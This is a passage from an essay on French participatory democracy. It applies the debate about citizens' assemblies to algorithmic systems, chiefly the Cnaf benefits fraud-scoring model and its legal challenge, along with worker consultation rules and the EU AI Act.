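Régnauld concluded from the 5G affair that an assembly needs real powers. Manon Loisel and Nicolas Rio, consultants who organise participatory exercises, reached a different conclusion in their 2024 book *Pour en finir avec la démocratie participative*. According to Talpin, in *Faut-il vraiment en finir avec la démocratie participative ?*, they argue that these exercises almost never influence decisions and leave out the disadvantaged people they are meant to reach. They would rather reform elected government itself. Lobbies and citizens would negotiate in the same room, with elected politicians acting as diplomats. They would also fill some seats in parliament by lot, in proportion to abstentions.

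The French record partly supports the complaint that consultative bodies lack influence. Participation added a liability question in 1998, helped put assisted dying before parliament and influenced parts of the climate law. It failed when a government had already committed itself, as with Bt176 and 5G. A stronger mandate would address the complaint, since even the power to suspend the 5G auction until Anses had reported would have changed what happened.

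Giving an assembly more power would not help the people who are absent from it, and could make their position worse. Quotas improve the mix of participants, and Talpin finds the charge a little severe because sortition does sometimes give a voice to people who are rarely heard. But quotas can't represent the reasons why some people refuse to take part, and those reasons matter more once the assembly can impose its decisions on them. Talpin also objects to the alternative, negotiation, because it does not make unequal parties equal. In a negotiation over 5G, the operators would have had engineers and lawyers, while the residents would have had to rely on what they had managed to read.

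In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in principle to letting panels chosen by lot make decisions. As Vandamme explains in *La voie longue et ardue de la participation*, she thinks citizens must be able to see themselves as the law's authors. They have some control over the representatives they elect but none over such a panel, whose members may well have changed their minds during months of study that nobody else went through. Letting the panel decide would mean asking everyone else to defer to it blindly. She would let assemblies alert the public, for instance to a minority's neglected demand, but not make policy.

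No French convention has had the power to decide, so French experience can't confirm her fear. The argument is still a strong objection to a veto. It is less persuasive as a defence of how France chose 5G, because few people vote in a presidential election on how the state allocates radio frequencies. Vandamme replies that an assembly can have real influence without making the final decision. He points to the German-speaking community of Belgium, where a permanent citizens' council calls assemblies whose recommendations go to parliament. A power to suspend a project for a fixed period would be consistent with his reply if parliament could override the suspension.

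Thierry Pech, who heads Terra Nova and co-chaired the climate convention's governing committee, wants conventions to work as partners of elected institutions. They would help prepare bills, ideally inside parliament and with some elected members on the panel. The government would commit to a goal beforehand, reply to each proposal and, if it rejected one, propose another with equivalent effect. He gives the example of a pension reform in which citizens prefer higher contributions and ministers prefer a later retirement age, either of which would balance the accounts.

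A duty to give a reasoned reply would have improved the handling of most of the climate proposals, which ministers could weaken without saying how they would make up the lost emission cuts. It works badly for a moratorium, which no other measure can replace. A reasoned reply about whether to wait is of little use once the state has sold the frequencies and the operators have built their masts. For new technologies, the reply has to come before the decision. The environment code already requires this order for large building projects that go to a CNDP debate, so extending it to a network would be a smaller step than giving an assembly a veto.

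Some of the decisions are made at EU level. The Commission approved Bt176, and EU law set the deadline for 5G, so a French assembly's decision would not have changed either, even if it had bound the French government. National governments can sometimes reopen such questions. In June 1999 the French delegation called for a halt to new EU authorisations of GM crops and in effect obtained it. Its grounds included poor labelling and traceability, which the panel had asked ministers to fix a year earlier.

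## What the proposals would mean for AI and algorithmic systems

Benayoun has said very little on record about AI. At the Fonda she named it as one of the different things people call *le numérique*, but Marti explained how it works and raised its energy use and underpaid moderators. Benayoun's closest remark to a view on chatbots was a warning about technical devices in general, recorded by Benayoun and colleagues, that excessive or passive use can damage reading, writing, imagination and creativity. She gave no evidence for this. We can therefore only infer what she would want for a particular AI system from her views on who should decide and when.

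Benayoun's association, Le Mouton numérique, is one of the organisations suing the French family benefits agency over a score the agency uses to choose which claimants to check. Amnesty International (2024) published an English text of the complaint, which lists the association as the tenth applicant. The lawsuit shows the association's position on the score, but not Benayoun's own view.

### How the benefits score works

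The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) heads a network of local offices that pay benefits to 13.8 million households. The amounts depend largely on what people declare about their income, work and family. The rules are complicated, so many declarations contain mistakes. The score estimates how likely a file is to contain a large overpayment.

A new version came into use in January 2026. In Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the agency explains that its statisticians started from 12,000 files that inspectors had checked at random. They looked for overpayments that came to at least €600 and had lasted at least six months, and found them in 18% of the files. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating a probability *p* from a list of characteristics:

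log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a fact about the household, such as whether it receives a certain benefit, and each b is the weight the statisticians estimated for it. A positive weight raises the score. For example, if a household starts at the average risk of 18% and has one characteristic that doubles the odds, its estimated risk rises to about 30%.

The formula has 17 variables for periods before the state began filling in claimants' income declarations for them, and 11 for periods since. In the earlier version, the score rises if a claimant receives the minimum income benefit (RSA), has a child over 19 or has a partner without work. An income above one and a half times the minimum wage lowers it. Cnaf left out sex, nationality and address, along with records of earlier checks and of how often people contact their office. Cnaf also fixes the weights for several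 years, which prevents the results of past checks from feeding back into the score.

A high score puts a file near the top of the list from which inspectors choose whom to check, but does not itself cut anyone's benefits. Cnaf stresses that the score led to only 166,000 checks in 2024, less than 1% of the total. But 92% of all checks were automatic corrections based on data from other public bodies. The score accounted for 46% of in-person checks, the most intrusive kind, which inspectors made at people's homes or at the benefits office.

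Single-parent families are overrepresented at the top of the list. According to Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), they made up 49% of the top 1% of scores under the previous model. Inspectors check almost everyone in that group. Single parents have more large overpayments than average, at 31% of files against 18%, and account for 27% of all such cases, which implies that they are about 16% of claimant households. Their rate of large overpayments is therefore 1.7 times the average, but their share of the highest scores is three times their share of households. A ranking can exaggerate a real difference in this way even if every probability in it is accurate, because inspectors start at the top and stop when they run out of time.

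### The case before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations took the agency to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on 15 October 2024, relying on data protection law and the ban on discrimination. The first applicant listed is La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association. In a later brief, it and its partners argued that targeting single-parent families discriminates directly on grounds of sex.

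French law allows an authority to use a sensitive criterion if the aim is legitimate and the means are necessary and appropriate. Cnaf argues that it has to consider people's economic situation because most of the benefits concerned are means-tested. It also says that a person, not the software, decides on each check. Its ethics committee heard that inspectors had left 37% of the files scoring 0.9 or more unchecked for a year, which gives this claim some support. But the committee also heard that a court could treat the score as an automated decision if the score largely determines what the inspector does.

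The coalition had grown to 25 organisations by January 2026, with new members including the CGT trade union and a movement of single mothers. That month it published a statement, included in La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), which said the Défenseur des droits had confirmed in observations to the court that the algorithm discriminates. The coalition wanted the judges to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and expected a hearing in spring 2026. It is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has since ruled.

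Cnaf had meanwhile replaced the model. The coalition's statement still lists disability benefit among the factors that raise a score, but the 2026 formula no longer includes any disability benefit. The applicants replied in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) that the new version discriminates too. A lawsuit can force an agency to justify itself, and this one probably contributed to Cnaf's decision to publish its source code in January 2026, after earlier refusals. But the lawsuit began more than a decade after Cnaf started scoring claimants, and judges can only decide whether the score is lawful, while people might reasonably reject even a lawful score.

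### What claimants could have changed

Cnaf did hold a discussion before it deployed the new model. In March 2025 it set up an ethics committee with legal and technical experts, board members, staff and user representatives. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the model as the first product of this approach. The committee asked for figures on nationality and disability as well as family situation, and criticised a confusing category that mixed single parents with several other groups.

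The November meeting took place about two months before deployment, when the larger choices were already hard to reopen. Someone raised the possibility of targeting overpayments of €1,000 instead of €600, but Cnaf had compared targets in June and found no better threshold. Testing a new one would have meant building another complete model, which the minutes describe as a disproportionate amount of work. According to the minutes, the only way to avoid using claimants' economic situation was random selection, which would have meant giving up the model.

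The kind of debate Benayoun wants would have started with that last option, before the statisticians began work. A witness at an Assemblée nationale hearing on public algorithms likewise demanded that officials ask why they should automate a task, as well as how. With random checks, inspectors would find fewer errors for the same effort, but the checks would still be useful because 18% of randomly chosen files contain a large overpayment. Some deputies have proposed a middle course in an Assemblée nationale amendment. Where nothing points to fraud, inspectors would choose files at random, without regard to income, family situation or benefits received.

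Citizens could also have asked why the score is used to find only overpayments. Cnaf's reason is that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. This makes sense if the aim is to correct the accounts, but a parent who has gone a year without money they were owed might still want the agency to look just as hard for underpayments. Citizens don't need statistical training to choose between these aims.

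Paid claimants would have brought knowledge that the committee lacked. Only one of the 14 people listed at the November meeting represented users' associations. The participants suspected that households often fail to update a partner's work status, which would explain why having a partner declared as inactive raises the risk. People who fill in the form could have told them whether the question is confusing, and a better form might prevent the error. The state's pre-filled income declarations already work this way. In the version of the model that accounts for these declarations, single parents' share of the top 5% of scores falls from 43% to 40%.

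Payment alone might have got claimants a clearer form or more time between checks, but the scoring would have continued. With a power to refuse, they could have rejected the model when Cnaf wanted to renew it in January 2026, or capped the number of checks it could trigger. A cap matters because pre-filled declarations make many other checks unnecessary, and Cnaf plans to use some of the freed capacity for checks based on the score. Rejecting the model would have left the automatic corrections in place, but Cnaf would have had to find another way to choose many of its in-person checks, and would have lost a tool that detected 26% of its fraud cases in 2024.

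A citizens' assembly might not refuse. Cnaf's benefits reach nearly half the population, but many recipients get only family allowances and have little reason to fear a high score. An assembly that mirrored the country would include few people on RSA, and the other members might welcome more checks on RSA recipients. Cnaf reports that its offices detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million the year before, and such figures are persuasive. Claimants would therefore need reserved seats, and the ban on discrimination would still have to limit what a majority could approve.

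The question also goes beyond one agency. Défenseur des droits' *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026) describes the use of algorithms across benefit bodies and the employment service as uneven but strongly encouraged. A permanent assembly could examine this common policy, which separate debates on each model would probably miss.

### What workers can already demand

French employees have a stronger procedure than benefit claimants do. The Labour Code requires employers with at least 50 staff to consult the *comité social et économique* (CSE), the elected staff body, before introducing new technologies. The CSE can appoint an expert to study the project, and the employer normally pays 80% of the cost. The expert provides some of the independent advice that the book's proposals leave unspecified.

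Courts have enforced the duty against AI projects. In the case the Nanterre court decided on 14 February 2025, an employer had presented several AI applications to its CSE, then let staff begin using them before the CSE gave its opinion. The employer called this a pilot phase, but the judge held that it was already deployment and suspended the tools until the consultation ended. A court in Créteil made a similar order that July.

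The Nanterre order matters for any plan to introduce technology in stages. A supermarket could still try self-checkouts in ten shops, but it would have to consult staff before the trial, when they can still influence what the employer measures and what would count as failure.

An employer must consult the CSE but can go ahead even if its opinion is negative. The CSE usually has one month to give that opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and the law treats silence after the deadline as a negative opinion. The suspensions punished employers for skipping a step, and both employers could resume once they had completed it. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree. A similar rule in France would give workers something close to the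 "real powers" that Régnauld wants for citizens.

The European Union's AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but not to wait for the representatives' opinion. High-risk systems include many tools for hiring, assigning tasks and evaluating staff. The Act also lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better, so it would not prevent France from giving the CSE a right to refuse.

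The Act also requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow and how people can complain, and then notify a supervisory authority. The preamble suggests involving representatives of the people affected, but the Act does not require this. Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 December 2027.

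Cnaf's score may escape the assessment for years, or altogether. The 2024 text gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in service into line. The Commission's guidelines also place some uses of logistic regression outside the definition of AI, although the score affects a single mother in the same way whatever the law calls the formula. Benayoun complains that the term *le numérique* covers too many unlike things, but "AI" can be too narrow a term. A right to debate software that ranks people should depend on what the software does to them, not on the statistical method it uses.

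### What France has asked citizens about AI

The largest recent exercise was an international consultation before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The civic platform Make.org, the think tank The Future Society and their academic partners asked more than 11,000 citizens and about 200 experts and organisations how to shape AI to serve the public good. Citizens could submit short proposals online and vote on each other's. The organisers passed the results to the summit.

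An online consultation reaches many people cheaply, but the participants choose themselves and do not have to hear evidence or answer objections. The question also took AI's arrival for granted, just as the debate on the advertising screens took the screens for granted. Régnauld recalls that President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion, mostly private money, for new data centres in France. This was the main financial decision, and participants had no way to accept, reduce or refuse it.

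Montpellier's metropolitan authority tried something closer to a citizens' convention. About forty residents, drawn by lot, deliberated on AI from late 2023 and sent recommendations to their elected representatives, who kept the final decision. A local authority is a promising place for this because it buys software and runs services itself. It could promise not to sign a contract for a particular use of AI until residents had reported on it, which would give them more influence than a general opinion on AI. It could also keep a counter open for people who do not want to use a chatbot, as Régnauld's right not to digitise would require.

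### Whether a debate can keep up

AI may change faster than citizens can discuss it. At the Fonda, Marti pointed out that developments such as generative AI can quickly overtake legislation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and released a much stronger model, GPT-4, less than four months later. The climate convention lasted about nine months. By the end of a similar convention on AI, the systems members studied at the start might be well out of date.

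In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason for less alarm. They argue that even when AI methods advance quickly, adoption can go no faster than people and organisations change how they work. A laboratory can release a new model every few months, while the organisations that might use it take years to adapt.

The benefits score supports their argument. Cnaf built its previous model in 2018 from data that ended in March 2017, introduced it late in 2019 and kept it until January 2026. Six months of debate would hardly have mattered on that timescale. The subject would not have gone out of date either, because whether an agency should check poor households more often does not depend on the latest model. Citizens can keep up with AI more easily by deciding what it may be used for than by trying to judge how good it is.

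Large organisations do not always control how fast AI is adopted, though. Régnauld notes that the French are among the world's heaviest users of generative AI, and that companies are building it into software people already have. An employee can start using a chatbot without any deployment decision that a CSE or an assembly could examine. A supplier can also replace the model behind a service after citizens have approved the service. Permission would therefore have to cover a specific use and expire when the system changes substantially. Even that would do little about a capability that is dangerous as soon as a few people have it, because slow adoption by offices and ministries does not protect against those people.

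### What a French assembly could reach

National democratic control is easier to apply to Cnaf's score than to most chatbots. A French agency builds the score from French data to administer French law, and parliament could stop it. Régnauld writes that the AI systems running in France's data centres come mostly from the United States, where a French assembly has no authority over what companies train or when they release it. He also describes Vice-President J.D. Vance using the Paris summit to attack European regulation, so even rules on how AI is used may meet diplomatic pressure.

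An assembly could still recommend that schools not use a product, that ministries not use it to rank people, or that employers get staff agreement before using it. It could also examine whether France should supply land and electricity for more data centres. These decisions would affect foreign developers through their customers and infrastructure, but a company that lost its French public-sector customers could keep training the same model for other customers. Rules for the developers themselves would have to come mainly from the EU, which already sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, or from agreements with the countries where those developers work.

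This limit weakens the proposals most when the concern is that a powerful model exists, and least when the concern is a decision about someone in France. For example, a claimant in Seine-Saint-Denis could have a say in whether her benefits office uses an algorithm to score her without having any control over a laboratory in California.
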